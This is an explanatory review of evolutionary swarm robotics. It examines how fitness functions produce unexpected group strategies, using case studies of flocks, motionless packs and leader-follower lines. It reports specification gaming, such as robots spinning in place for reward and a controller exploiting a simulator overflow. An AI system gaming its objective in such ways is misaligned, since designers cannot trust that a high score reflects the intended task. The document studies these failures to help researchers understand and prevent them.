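# Unexpected group strategies in evolved robot swarms and what they show about fitness functions

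## How robot swarms are evolved, and what counts as an unexpected result

In evolutionary swarm robotics, an algorithm modelled on natural selection writes the control software for a group of robots, called a swarm. The swarm has no leader or central computer. Each robot is fairly simple and senses only what is near it, so the swarm's overall behaviour has to emerge from many robots acting alongside one another. Since the early 2000s, researchers have evolved swarms that gather in one place, search for objects, carry loads together or move in formation, in simulation and sometimes on real robots in a laboratory. The swarms often do their task in a way nobody planned, and occasionally they earn a high score while hardly doing the task at all.

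### A task for the group, a program for one robot

People who want a swarm describe what the group should achieve, such as bringing objects to a nest or exploring a building, but designers can only program the individual robots. As Kuckling (2023) explains in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, the designer has to predict how robots that act on local information will affect one another when many of them run the same software. Most designers do this by trial and error, which is slow, depends heavily on their skill and may never produce a good swarm.

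The designer writes a formula that scores what the whole group achieves, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for robot programs that score well, so the designer doesn't have to predict what group behaviour a program will produce. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) presents the method as attractive because nobody has to break the group's behaviour down into individual rules by hand. However, the formula has to capture everything the designer wants.

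That formula is the fitness function, and the program it scores is the controller. One cycle of the algorithm goes like this:

1. Encode a controller. It is usually a small artificial neural network, a set of weighted sums that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The algorithm stores the weights as a list of numbers and begins with a population of such lists, normally filled at random.
2. Copy it into every robot. A group whose robots all carry the same controller is a homogeneous group.
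3. Simulate the group for a few minutes of robot time.
4. Score the trial with the fitness function, which returns a single number.
5. Select parents once every list in the population has a score. Higher-scoring lists become parents more often.
6. Mutate. The algorithm copies the parents with small random changes to the numbers, and some versions also splice two parents together.
7. Repeat with the new population, often for hundreds of generations, and keep the best controller.

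An evolutionary run is one complete execution, from the starting population to the final controller. Several steps involve chance, so two runs with the same settings can end in quite different behaviours. Robots with identical controllers can also behave differently within a group, because robots that start in different places receive different sensor readings.

Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, used about as plain a version of this cycle as current work offers. Their wheeled robot had to fetch objects from a source area, cross a slope and leave them in a nest. Each controller came to fewer than two hundred numbers, and the population held 100 controllers. To pick a parent, the algorithm drew two at random and kept the better one; it then altered each number with a probability of 2%. A run lasted 100 generations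 and took about ten days on a desktop computer. They departed from the recipe in one respect: they simulated a single robot during evolution and copied the finished controller into two robots only for the tests. Their fitness function was

$$F = \sum_{m=1}^{7} h_m$$

where $h_m$ is 1 if object $m$ lies in the nest when the trial ends and 0 if it does not.

This sum doesn't measure how the objects get there, so the algorithm can settle on any method, including ones the designers never thought of. But it also gives the algorithm no guidance at the start, which researchers call the bootstrap problem. A robot that finds the source and then loses its way scores zero, the same as a robot that never moves. The runs took about 30 generations to consistently produce scores above zero.

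Leopardi and colleagues also split the job in two. They evolved "droppers", scored on the objects they sent down the slope into a cache, and "collectors", scored on the objects they carried from the cache to the nest. Both kinds learned their own half, but pairs of specialists did worse than two robots that each did the whole job. Two collectors had earned equal scores alone, but when each was paired with the best dropper, one formed the best specialist pair and the other formed the worst. The collector in the worst pair circled at one side of the cache and missed objects that landed elsewhere. Three runs of each kind are thin evidence about specialisation in general, but they show that the score a robot earns alone can be a poor guide to what it will contribute to a group.

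### Scoring each robot or scoring the group

If a score earned alone can mislead, the designer has to decide whose performance selection should reward. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested this choice in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* by simulating teams of ten robots, each about the size of two stacked sugar cubes, in an arena 50 centimetres square. In their hardest task, the arena held six small tokens, which one robot could push home, and four large ones, which needed at least two robots. A small token earned one point for the robot that delivered it, while a large token earned one point for every team member, whether or not it had helped. The team could therefore earn a total of 6 points from the small tokens and 40 from the large ones.

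Waibel and colleagues evolved robot teams under four arrangements, running each 20 times with 100 teams for 300 generations. The teams were either homogeneous or mixed, with a different controller in each robot, and the algorithm selected either the best individuals or the best teams. Mixed teams under individual selection collected most of the small tokens but very few of the large ones. When two robots push a large token home, all ten robots in the team get one point each, including any that were picking up small tokens at the time. A robot that competes with its team-mates for selection therefore lowers its own chances by helping them. Mixed teams under team selection collected a higher share of the large tokens than of the small ones, as did homogeneous teams under either form of selection.

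In homogeneous teams the level of selection made no significant difference, and the reason is arithmetic. The algorithm chose parents with a probability proportional to their score. If the robots of team $j$ earn $f_{j1}, \dots, f_{jN}$, the chance of drawing some robot from that team is

$$\frac{f_{j1} + \dots + f_{jN}}{\text{sum of all scores in the population}}$$

and this is also the chance of drawing the team by its total. Since every robot in the team carries the same controller, that controller has the same prospects either way. Waibel and colleagues found no difference under another rule either, which kept the best 30%.

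Copying one controller into every robot removes competition within the group, but it does not ensure that the fitness function measures group behavior. A designer can score a homogeneous swarm by adding up points that each robot could earn alone, and the total may be high whatever the robots do together.

### A swarm evolved in 2026

Díez and Aznar (2026) used an additive score of this kind to evolve a swarm in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*. Four simulated robots had to keep exploring a university corridor, about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, without hitting the walls or one another. Each robot had a camera, but they could not communicate. One neural network reduced the camera image to 32 numbers. A second network, with 3,704 adjustable weights that were identical in all four robots, selected one of four commands (forward, left,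 right or stop).

Díez and Aznar started from a network they had already trained to steer one robot around fixed obstacles, rather than from a random population. Each generation had 32 candidates. The better of their two algorithms handled selection and mutation statistically, by keeping the nine best candidates, computing their average and spread, and drawing the next 32 at random from around that average. It did this 2,000 times, with trials that grew from about 2.5 to 25 simulated minutes. During training, any collision ended the trial.

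Robots earned 5 points for each step forward and 0.5 for each turn, and lost 1 point for stopping and 10 for a collision. The intended task, meaning what the designers wanted, was exploration, but no term in the formula measures places visited. The designers chose the weights through pilot trials. In the rejected versions, robots rotated on the spot when turning earned too much, stood still when the penalty for stopping was too small, and drove recklessly when the penalty for collisions was too small. The spinning is a degenerate solution, a behaviour that earns a good score while leaving out most of the intended task. One robot could do it alone, so it is not a group strategy, which is a pattern that several robots produce together.

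Díez and Aznar guarded against such results by measuring exploration separately from the score. They divided the corridor into 22 sectors and counted how many the swarm visited. Their best controller averaged 20.38 sectors over 100 trials, against 20.91 for a hand-designed controller with laser scanners, a difference that was not statistically significant. Visiting more sectors did not always mean a higher score. One of the weaker controllers averaged 17.75 sectors and 1,196 points, while another averaged 16.93 sectors and 3,574 points.

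One of their settings also got stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better-scoring one exists. With extra random variation for only the first 100 generations, training reached its best average score, 396, at generation 67. With the extra variation kept on for 1,000 generations, it reached 628. Oddly, the controller from the stalled run did better in later tests. Each training score came from a single noisy trial, so neither score is very reliable on its own. All of the training and testing was done in simulation, and it is unclear how the controllers would perform on real robots.

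### What counts as a surprise

Whether spinning robots are a surprise depends on what their designers expected. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), the best-known collection of such cases, defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those expectations come from intuition, past experience or theory. The same swarm can therefore surprise one laboratory and not another.

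"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 first-hand accounts that researchers submitted after a call on the field's mailing lists, and sorts them into four categories. One is misspecified fitness functions, where the formula rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, scored them on their average speed over the ground and got tall, stiff bodies that fell over. Another category is unintended debugging, where the evolved behaviour exploits a fault in the software. In one case, a controller meant to brake landing aircraft applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The game characters that learned to walk up walls are another example.

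The category of exceeded expectations covers legitimate solutions that the experimenters had thought unlikely or impossible. When one team asked for a six-legged walk in which no foot touched the ground, the algorithm produced a robot that lay on its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues also put a group of robots that signalled with lights in this category. Another category, convergence with biology, covers results that resemble something in nature. In Tom Ray's Tierra system, for example, some of the self-copying computer programs became parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code.

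These categories depend partly on what the designers wanted. The elbow-walker met its specification exactly, and it counts as a triumph because its makers were happy with it. If they had needed the robot to carry a camera on its back, the same gait would count as a case of a misspecified fitness function.

One weakness of the collection as evidence is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. A reader who has just learned that creatures scored on speed evolved to fall over may think the result was obvious. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this bias and to trust the experimenters' reports of their own surprise. That is reasonable, but unless somebody wrote down a prediction beforehand, the evidence depends on the experimenters' memory of what they expected.

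The other weakness is selective reporting. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific articles conventionally present the final successful experiments as if nobody had run any others. Fitness functions that went wrong are therefore left out, and published papers understate how often this happens. Díez and Aznar, for example, mention their spinning robots in only one sentence, in the discussion of the reward formula, and don't give the value of the turning reward that produced them. The anecdotes are biased in the opposite direction, because Lehman and colleagues picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection from stories that people already thought worth telling. The figure of 32 out of 90 reflects the editors' choices and can't be used to estimate the share of evolutionary runs that end in a surprise. Estimating that share requires experiments that report every run and the behaviour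 it ended in.

### Search failure and specification failure

*From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (Doncieux, 2014) notes that the fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. A run can produce an unwanted result if the function does either badly. In a specification failure, the function gives its highest scores to behaviour that does not accomplish the intended task. This allows what AI researchers call specification gaming, which is satisfying the stated objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. In a search failure, the algorithm misses a behaviour that the function would have scored higher.

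Specification failures and search failures need different repairs. Doncieux and Mouret's 2014 review *Beyond black-box optimization* divides the field's techniques into "goal refiners", which add requirements to change which behaviour scores best, and "process helpers", which make the search more efficient without changing which behaviour scores best. A designer who mistakes a specification failure for a search failure will choose a process helper, which will make the search find the wrong behaviour more reliably.

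The fitness function can itself cause a search failure, however. Some functions score the right behaviour highest but still lead the algorithm away from it, because the early improvements they reward all lead towards a local optimum. Researchers call such functions deceptive. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* warns that the algorithm may then fail no matter how varied its population is.

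As an invented example, take ten robots that should carry objects to a nest and that, after 300 generations, drive in circles instead. Either of these pairs of scores could lie behind it:

- Search failure: carrying would score 90, and the run ended with circling at 40.
- Specification failure: carrying would score 40, and the run ended with circling at 90.

An observer would see the same circling robots in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to write a carrying controller by hand, score it with the same fitness function and compare its score with the circling controller's.

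## One scoring rule, three formations: flock, amoeba and rose

An early experiment in evolving robot groups reported how every run ended. The same unwanted behaviour appeared under one setting because the search failed and under another because it was the correct answer. In *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi (2003) wanted four simulated robots to gather into a group and then travel together towards a light. All four had the same controller. Each had infrared sensors for nearby objects, light sensors, and directional microphones that picked up the continuous sound the other robots made. A robot could therefore tell roughly where the light and its companions were.

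The population held 100 candidate controllers, and a run lasted 100 generations. Baldassarre and colleagues repeated the evolution ten times with each setting of the fitness function, which was

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,W C_t + (1-W)\,S_t\,\right]$$

Here $C_t$ is how compact the group is at time step $t$, $S_t$ is its score for speed towards the light, and $W$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A group moving towards the light at full speed has an $S_t$ of 1, and a group standing still has an $S_t$ of 0.5, because values below 0.5 are for groups that move away.

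With $W$ at 0.75, the ten runs ended in three kinds of formation:

- The flock is what the designers had in mind. The robots stay close together and head for the light quickly, some in front and some behind.
- The amoeba also stays in one clump, but its robots keep changing places, so the clump alters its shape as it creeps towards the light.
- The rose is a tight pack of robots that stays where it is.

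One run produced a flock, three produced types of amoeba and six produced types of rose. The task was to gather and travel, but the most common formation, the rose, gathered without travelling.

### What moving was worth

A motionless group already gets half of the speed score, so moving can earn only the other half. At $W = 0.75$, the speed score counts for a quarter of the total, so going from standstill to full speed adds at most $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. At $W = 0.5$, the maximum gain is 0.25.

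Moving also tends to loosen a group. Suppose a rose has compactness $C_r$ and a flock has compactness $C_f$ and speed score $S_f$. The flock scores higher when

$$(1-W)(S_f - 0.5) > W\,(C_r - C_f)$$

A flock at full speed can therefore be less compact than the rose by up to $(1-W)/2W$ and still score higher. The table gives this margin for three weights, along with the results of ten runs at each weight.

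| Weight $W$ on compactness | Most that moving can add | Compactness a full-speed flock can give up | Flocks | Amoebas | Roses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Ten runs per setting is a small sample. If the weight made no difference, a gap as large as six roses against none would occur in about 1% of such comparisons, and a gap as large as one flock against six in about 6% (Fisher's exact test). We can therefore be fairly confident that the lower weight got rid of the roses, and somewhat less confident that it produced more flocks. The difference between 0.75 and 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

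Six of the ten runs at $W = 0.75$ produced roses, but the only flock had the highest score. The fitness function therefore ranked the behaviours in the order the designers wanted, and the six roses arose because the algorithm failed to find the flock, the best-scoring behaviour.

Baldassarre and colleagues also ran the two extreme weights as controls. At $W = 1$ only compactness counts, and the margin in the table shrinks to zero. A motionless rose is then optimal under the formula, which would be a specification failure if the goal were still for the robots to reach the light. Only speed counts at $W = 0$, so four robots would not lower their score by ignoring one another and driving straight at the light.

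The roses at $W = 0.8$ are harder to judge because no run at that weight found a flock to compare them with. To beat a rose, a flock must gain more than three times as much in speed score as it loses in compactness at $W = 0.75$, and more than four times as much at $W = 0.8$. Rescoring the flock from the earlier runs at the new weight would show whether it beats the roses there, and would take one simulation.

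As $W$ falls, the left side of the inequality grows and the right side shrinks, so a flock that beats a rose at 0.75 beats it by more at 0.5. Lowering the weight kept the flock ahead of the rose and made the flock easier to reach. In the terms of *Beyond black-box optimization*, the lower weight acted mainly as a process helper, although the designers changed the fitness function, where one would expect goal refiners.

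### Leaders and followers with the same controller

The flock is the best formation but the hardest to find. Baldassarre and colleagues explain that its robots have to play different parts, although they all run the same program. In a rose, every robot can follow the same rule all the time, which is to go where the others are. In a flock, a robot at the front has to keep moving toward the light without turning back to join the others, while a robot at the rear has to keep up with the ones ahead. The group needs both roles because four followers would go nowhere and four leaders would have nothing to keep them together.

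Baldassarre and colleagues call this situated specialisation, meaning that a robot's function in the group depends on its position and changes when its position does. Another team, of three identical robots, divided its work on the same principle. The controller has to contain both behaviours and use the sensors to choose between them, which is hard to evolve through small random changes to a list of numbers.

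The weight probably matters because it affects whether half-learned versions of the skill survive. If a mutation in a population of roses makes the robots move toward the light a little more strongly, they gain some speed but lose some compactness until they can also keep formation. At $W = 0.75$, a unit of compactness is worth three units of speed score, so most such mutations lower the fitness and selection removes them. At $W = 0.5$, the two are worth the same, and more of the intermediate steps survive.

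### Motionless groups in later experiments

If the rose depended only on the generous speed score for standing still, a stricter score should prevent it. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Trianni and López-Ibáñez, 2015) used a stricter score. Ten simulated robots started at random positions in a circle of one metre radius and had to move off as a group. The motion score was the distance the centre of the group travelled, divided by the furthest a single robot could go, so a group that stood still scored zero for motion. The cohesion score fell as the robots' average distance from that centre grew. Trianni and López-Ibáñez added the two scores, varying the weight on motion from 0.2 to 0.8.

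Packed, motionless groups appeared even when the weight on motion was 0.8. At that weight, a motionless pack with perfect cohesion scores 0.2, while a group moving at full speed with half the cohesion would score 0.9, so the formula's ranking does not explain the packs. Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe them as local optima that are difficult to escape. Robots that start moving before they can line up with one another head in different directions, so the group loses cohesion, and its centre hardly moves because much of their movement cancels out.

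Their remedy was an algorithm for multi-objective optimisation, which keeps motion and cohesion as separate scores instead of adding them, and looks for candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Fast but scattered groups can then survive alongside tight but motionless ones, and later generations can improve on either. Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared the methods over twenty runs per setting. The weighted sum did much worse with equal weights, the natural choice for a designer with no prior knowledge. For most combinations of motion and cohesion, the share of runs that reached them was at least 60 percentage points higher with separate scores. Every run with separate scores also produced some groups that were reasonably good at both.

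The designer still has work to do after such a run, because it returns a range of compromises, including the packs and the groups that split up. Trianni and López-Ibáñez also found that a single score searches more efficiently when a good one exists. They think such scores are rare in evolutionary robotics, and they admit that much past research hid the effort of finding a fitness function that worked.

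A simpler example, with one robot in a looping maze, shows how sensitive a weighted sum can be to its weights. The robot scored points for driving fast and straight and for staying away from walls. With a weight of 0.2 on driving, evolution got stuck on robots that kept clear of the walls and did little else. With 0.6, it mostly found robots that drove fast and ignored the walls. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 gave robots that did both, so the usable range was narrow, and a designer could not have worked it out from the task alone.

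Multiplying the two scores, as the original version of this maze experiment did, rules out robots that are very bad at either one. But it led to robots that spun quickly away from every obstacle, always in the same direction, and got trapped in parts of the maze, covering less than a fifth of it. Robots that followed the wall explored far better but scored lower on speed. Here the formula itself was at fault, because it measured speed and clearance when the designers wanted exploration.

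A motionless group appeared again in simulated flocks of 200 birdlike agents. In *EvoFlock*, Reynolds (2026) used a genetic algorithm to tune the 15 numbers that control a hand-written flocking program. Early versions scored spacing between neighbours and obstacle avoidance, but not speed. Reynolds reports an "annoyingly large" region of the search space that led to a speed of zero. A motionless flock can't hit anything and can keep its spacing indefinitely, so standing still could fully satisfy both scores. This looks like the rose from 2003, but it is a specification failure because the fitness function had no term for speed. Reynolds fixed it by adding a score for flying at about 20 metres per second.

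Reynolds also multiplies the scores for each part, after raising any zero to 0.01 so that one failure doesn't hide differences in the others. A motionless flock with perfect spacing and no collisions scores 0.01. Averaging the three scores would give it about 0.67.

Evidence from physical robots suggests that it is better to keep the scores separate. In *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms under Concurrent Design Criteria*, Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues used algorithms to design swarms for missions with two criteria, and tested the results in realistic simulations and on real robots. The best swarms came from methods that did not combine the criteria into one number. Those methods also built controllers from ready-made modules, which helped independently.

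### Robots that learned to walk and not to gather

The imbalance can also favour walking over gathering. In *Enhancing Aggregation in Locomotor Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Pagliuca and Vitanza gave five simulated four-legged robots nearly the same task as in 2003. The robots had to walk towards a target and come together on the way. They had identical controllers and started in the shape of a cross. Over 30 runs, they learned to walk but never to gather. In most of the runs that Pagliuca and Vitanza examined closely, the robots kept the cross formation all the way.

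Each robot earned points for progress, lost some for straining its motors and joints, and earned up to one point per time step for its distance from the others:

$$D_i = e^{-100\,m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the average amount, in metres, by which robot $i$'s distances from its four team-mates differ from a target of 1.5 metres. (Pagliuca and Vitanza had removed a small bonus from the one-robot version of the formula, because robots could collect it by standing still.)

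This curve is so steep that an average miss of one centimetre cuts the reward to 0.37, and a miss of five centimetres cuts it to below 0.01. Robots that come several metres closer together gain practically nothing, so selection doesn't favour them. Five robots on flat ground also can't all be 1.5 metres from one another. At most one of them, with the other four in a ring around it, can earn the full point, so the group's average can hardly exceed 0.2 per step. The evolved robots averaged 1,769 points in trials of up to 1,000 steps, nearly all of it from walking. The best possible formation would have raised that by about a tenth.

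Pagliuca and Vitanza attribute the result to the different scales of the two scores and to the conflict between the objectives, since a robot that turns towards its team-mates makes less progress towards the target. Both explanations are reasonable, but the robots had a more basic handicap because they couldn't detect each other. The controller's 28 inputs covered the robot's height, tilt, velocity, joints, feet and the direction of the target, and none gave information about the other robots. The robots couldn't have evolved to approach their team-mates under any fitness function. Anyone who tried to write a gathering controller by hand would have noticed this at once, because the task was impossible without that information.

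A follow-up in 2025 dealt with all three problems. Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza, in *How to Evolve Aggregation in Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each robot a camera that detected others up to 8 metres away. They replaced the distance reward with a much broader curve,

$$D_i = 7\,e^{-m_i^2/64}$$

which still pays 2.6 points at an average miss of 8 metres. And they split the evolution into two phases. The robots first learned only to walk. In the second phase they earned the new distance reward plus a tenth of the old reward for progress, which Pagliuca and colleagues kept so that the robots wouldn't forget how to walk.

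With the new reward, five wheeled robots in a walled arena formed a compact group near the centre when gathering was their only task. The walking robots improved only slightly. In most cases they finished in something like the original cross, and sometimes they scattered. Pagliuca and colleagues measured dispersion as the sum of the robots' squared distances from the centre of the group, scaled by robot size. The walking robots' dispersion generally rose during a trial and ended at an average of 223 over ten runs, although two of the best cases finished at 86 and 97.

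Average fitness rose from 1,655 before the switch to 4,445 at the end, but most of that increase comes from the new formula, which rewards robots for being within several metres of one another. Since progress counted for only a tenth as much, more than four points per step must have come from the distance reward, which corresponds to an average miss of five to six metres. A tight group would have earned almost seven points per step whether it walked or not. So in the second phase even a motionless rose would have outscored the walking robots by a wide margin, and the algorithm didn't find that solution either.

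The 2003 robots gathered but neglected to travel, while these did the reverse, even though the formula by then heavily favoured gathering. In both cases, the robots neglected the part of the task that depended on coordination. As Pagliuca and colleagues point out, a four-legged robot can walk alone, but gathering depends on what the others do. The order of training may have added to the difficulty. Some of the robots developed a gait like a horse's gallop, which covers ground very well but leaves little chance to adjust to a neighbour.

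It is still unclear how much of the failure came from the conflict between walking and gathering, because the successful wheeled robots had other advantages. They had walls around them, had much simpler bodies, and evolved for 1.5 billion simulation steps, although their scores levelled off after around 500 million steps. The four-legged robots evolved for 100 million steps in total and spent half of them learning to walk.

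## Identical robots that divided the work among themselves

Three identical robots, much simpler than the four-legged walkers, did learn to coordinate, both in simulation and on real hardware. In *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003) gave them the task of moving one metre as a group. The best controller produced a line in which the front robot drives backwards and the group moves only while there is a robot at the rear. The fitness function had no term for lines, leaders or roles.

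Each robot was a box about 17 cm square with two driven wheels and a top speed of about 6 cm/s. Its controller received readings from four infrared sensors, two at the front and two at the back. Each sensor sent out a beam and measured how much light returned, so it could detect another robot up to about 18 cm away. It also picked up other robots' beams from up to about 30 cm away. Each reading combined both kinds of light, so a controller couldn't tell a reflection from another robot's beam, or a near robot at a bad angle from a distant one at a good angle. The robots also had cameras and compasses, but Quinn and colleagues didn't let the controllers use them, and the robots didn't send each other messages.

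### A score for moving together

Quinn and colleagues evolved the controllers in simulation, using homogeneous groups. The robots started close together, facing in random directions, and had three minutes. The score for a trial was

$$P \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(d_t, D_{t-1})\left(1 - \tanh\frac{s_t}{20}\right)$$

It has a term each for distance, dispersal and collisions:

- Distance: $d_t$ is how far the centre of the group is from its starting point at time step $t$, in centimetres, and $D_{t-1}$ is the furthest it had been before. When the group sets a new record, $f$ is the improvement, $d_t - D_{t-1}$. Otherwise it is zero, and it stays at zero once the group has covered the full 100 cm. Driving to and fro therefore earns nothing.
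- Dispersal: $s_t$ is zero while every robot is within sensor range of at least one other. If a robot strays, $s_t$ is the distance by which it is out of range. Being 10 cm too far away cuts the reward for progress to 54%, and being 40 cm too far away cuts it to less than 4%.
- Collisions: $P = 1 - c/40$, where $c$ is the number of collisions, so each one costs 2.5% of the score. The trial ends early if there are too many.

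A controller's fitness was its average over 60 trials, and later over 100.

A group that stands still scores zero, so this task has no equivalent of the rose. Splitting up hardly pays either. Suppose one robot drives straight away from two others that stay put. The centre of the group moves a third as far as the driver, so after leaving sensor range the driver can add at most

$$\frac{1}{3}\int_0^\infty \left(1 - \tanh\frac{s}{20}\right) ds = \frac{20 \ln 2}{3} \approx 4.6$$

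points, however far it goes. Two robots that abandon the third can add about 9. Only a group that stays together can get anywhere near 100, which is what the designers wanted.

*Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System* (Quinn, Smith and colleagues, 2002), a longer account of the same experiment, prints a plus instead of a minus in front of the tanh. With a plus, robots would score up to twice as much for progress made while out of contact. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, since the text beside the formula describes the term as a reduction.

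Quinn and colleagues expected part of the result. They thought it inevitable that the robots would take different roles, "for example, a leader and two followers", and that the group would first arrange itself and then travel. They did not know what the arrangement would be or how the robots would reach it, so they let evolution choose the network's number of neurons, connections and weights.

### The line and its three roles

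The best team travels in single file. The front robot faces the middle one and drives in reverse, while the other two drive forwards. All three swing from side to side, and Quinn and colleagues describe their movement in the speeded-up video as almost snake-like. The robots keep in touch almost entirely by sensing one another's beams directly. These beams carry nearly twice as far as a reflection, although Quinn and colleagues had first described them as interference that made the readings harder to interpret.

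The line advances at just over 1 cm/s, about a sixth of what one robot can do alone. Such a slow pace could evolve because the fitness function gave no extra points for finishing sooner. At 1 cm/s, the line covers the metre in about 100 seconds, which leaves 80 seconds for the robots to get into line.

Since the controllers are identical, the robots need some way to settle who goes where. Quinn and colleagues give a simplified version of the rules that the network follows:

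1. A robot that senses nothing drives in a small clockwise circle.
2. A robot that senses something in front turns towards it.
3. A robot that senses something only behind it turns more tightly clockwise.

When one robot meets another, the result depends on which part of the other robot it approaches. The sides have no sensors, so a robot that approaches from the side gets no reaction. A robot that comes up from behind makes the other one turn sideways. When two robots meet front to front, each turns towards the other, and they settle into a stable pair that swings back and forth without going anywhere. Eventually the third robot comes up behind one of them. That robot, now in the middle, starts to move forwards, and its partner becomes the leader, backing away ahead of it. Sometimes the third robot first breaks up the pair and takes one of the places itself.

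Quinn and colleagues then tampered with the moving line to find out what each robot contributed.

| Change to the moving line | What the robots did |
|---|---|
| Take away the rear robot | The other two stayed face to face but stopped travelling. They set off again when the rear robot came back. |
| Take away the front robot | The middle robot turned round to the rear robot, and the two formed a stationary pair. |
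| Turn the middle robot through 180 degrees | The line set off in the opposite direction, and the front and rear robots swapped roles. |
| Put the rear robot behind the front robot | The line set off in the opposite direction, and each robot took the role that fitted its new place. |

The rear robot does more than follow. The middle robot advances only while it senses something behind it, so the line doesn't travel without the rear one. The front robot keeps the middle one facing the right way. Taking away the middle robot shows little, because the other two are then out of range of each other. The last two tests show that the roles depend on position, as they did in the flock. If each controller had stored its role in memory, a robot would have kept that role after the line changed direction. The networks do rely on short-lived internal activity, but not to store roles. Quinn and colleagues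 describe what they observed without saying how often they repeated the tests, but the effects are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

In 1995 the roboticist Maja Matarić, who had designed many robot groups by hand, came close to predicting that robots like these would fail. The 2002 account quotes her as writing that robots with only infrared sensors "cannot distinguish between other agents heading toward and away from them", and so can't choose whom to follow. That is true of a single sensor reading, but the evolved robots get around it by reacting to each other. A robot approached from the front turns to face the newcomer, while a robot approached from behind does not. Quinn and colleagues believe such a system would be extremely difficult to design by hand, but they didn't test this and concede that it is hard to prove.

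### From the simulator to the floor

Quinn and colleagues carried out ten evolutionary runs and stopped four early because they looked unpromising. The other six went on for 3,000 to 5,000 generations. The table shows how the best controller from each performed, both on average over 5,000 simulated trials and on the real robots.

| Mean score (out of 100) | Standard deviation | Performance on real robots |
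|---|---|---|
| 99.71 | 3.6 | 100 successes in 100 trials |
| 99.22 | 6.4 | No apparent loss |
| 98.50 | 6.6 | No apparent loss |
| 95.04 | 11.7 | Noticeably worse than in simulation |
| 93.01 | 18.7 | Noticeably worse than in simulation |
| 89.78 | 24.8 | Noticeably worse than in simulation |

All six controllers had a median score of 100. Even the weakest usually did the task perfectly, but it sometimes failed badly, which lowered its average.

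Quinn and colleagues systematically tested only the best team on physical robots. Its hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The trials covered every combination of three robots from the four the laboratory owned, so the strategy didn't depend on the quirks of one trio. The researchers had varied the simulator's settings from trial to trial to prepare the controllers for real hardware. They expected weaker controllers, which had not yet adapted to the full range of settings, to transfer less well. They had also expected to need to adjust the simulator, and they admit that getting it right the first time probably involved some luck.

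Six of the ten runs solved the task, at least one of them with a line led by a reversing robot. We can't tell from these runs how often evolution produces this strategy, because the six successful teams behaved in significantly different ways and Quinn and colleagues described only the best one in detail.

When the line came to a wall, it stopped and stayed there, because its controller had evolved without walls. Quinn and colleagues started a new run from the same controller, this time in a walled arena with six-minute trials. They also had to change the distance term, because a group in a closed space soon can no longer set new distance records. The new version measured progress from the place where the group had last come near a wall, and that reference point changed only when the group reached a different wall.

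After about 700 generations the team could leave a wall again. The middle robot broke away from the front robot's beams and turned round to face the rear robot, and the line went back the way it had come, with the front and rear robots' positions swapped. The robots had evolved to do for themselves what the experimenters had done by turning the middle robot by hand. The manoeuvre took between 20 seconds and a minute. Quicker turns would have scored higher, but Quinn and colleagues suspect that a pair that separated more easily at a wall would also have separated in open space.

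### An approach that became a signal

The reversing leader had appeared in an earlier experiment with two robots. *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (Quinn, 2001) simulated pairs of Kheperas, small cylindrical laboratory robots whose infrared sensors reach just under 5 cm. Each pair had ten seconds to move 25 cm without colliding or losing contact. The scoring formula was much like the later experiment's, and both robots always received the same score. Of 30 runs, 27 succeeded, and in every successful run one robot led and the other followed.

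In the run that Quinn analysed, both robots begin by rotating anticlockwise. The first to face its partner moves in until it almost touches, then waits, rocking back and forth. When the second robot finishes turning, it reverses away and the first follows. The close approach works as a signal that makes the other robot lead. The evolved network used only two of the eight sensors for this. If the sensor by the left wheel stays at or near its maximum for three time steps, the robot reverses. If a front sensor detects the partner first, the robot moves forwards and so gives the signal itself.

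A signal is useless until another robot responds to it, and a response is useless until there is a signal. Quinn went back through the generations of this run to find out how the two could have begun:

- By generation 20, the robots simply switched on both motors and drove straight ahead. This moved the centre of the pair and earned some points, although the robots soon lost contact.
- Between generations 50 and 100 they evolved to stop or turn when something was close. Two robots that met head-on now got stuck, each edging forwards and backing off.
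- By generation 110, some robots backed away after being stuck for a while. The partner no longer had an obstacle in front of it, so it drove on and in effect followed.
- Until around generation 370, the population contained both robots that reversed and robots that didn't. A mixed pair could travel, while two of a kind stayed stuck. Each type became better at its own role.

The complete behaviour, in which every robot could either lead or follow, took roughly another thousand generations to develop. Following thus began as driving straight ahead, and leading as a way out of a collision.

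This history suggests why a division of roles was easier to reach here than for the 2003 flock, whose leaders and followers were rare. Each early step improved the score before the next one appeared. Quinn also paired each robot with many different partners, so the population could keep leaders and followers as separate types for more than 200 generations. A homogeneous group can't do that because all its robots have the same controller. However, this explanation rests on a close reading of one run, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare their success rates directly.

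Quinn was looking for communication and presented the result as a proof of concept, so the signal was not a complete surprise. Earlier work had also suggested to him that the task needed a leader and a follower. But nobody had specified that the signal would evolve from collision avoidance.

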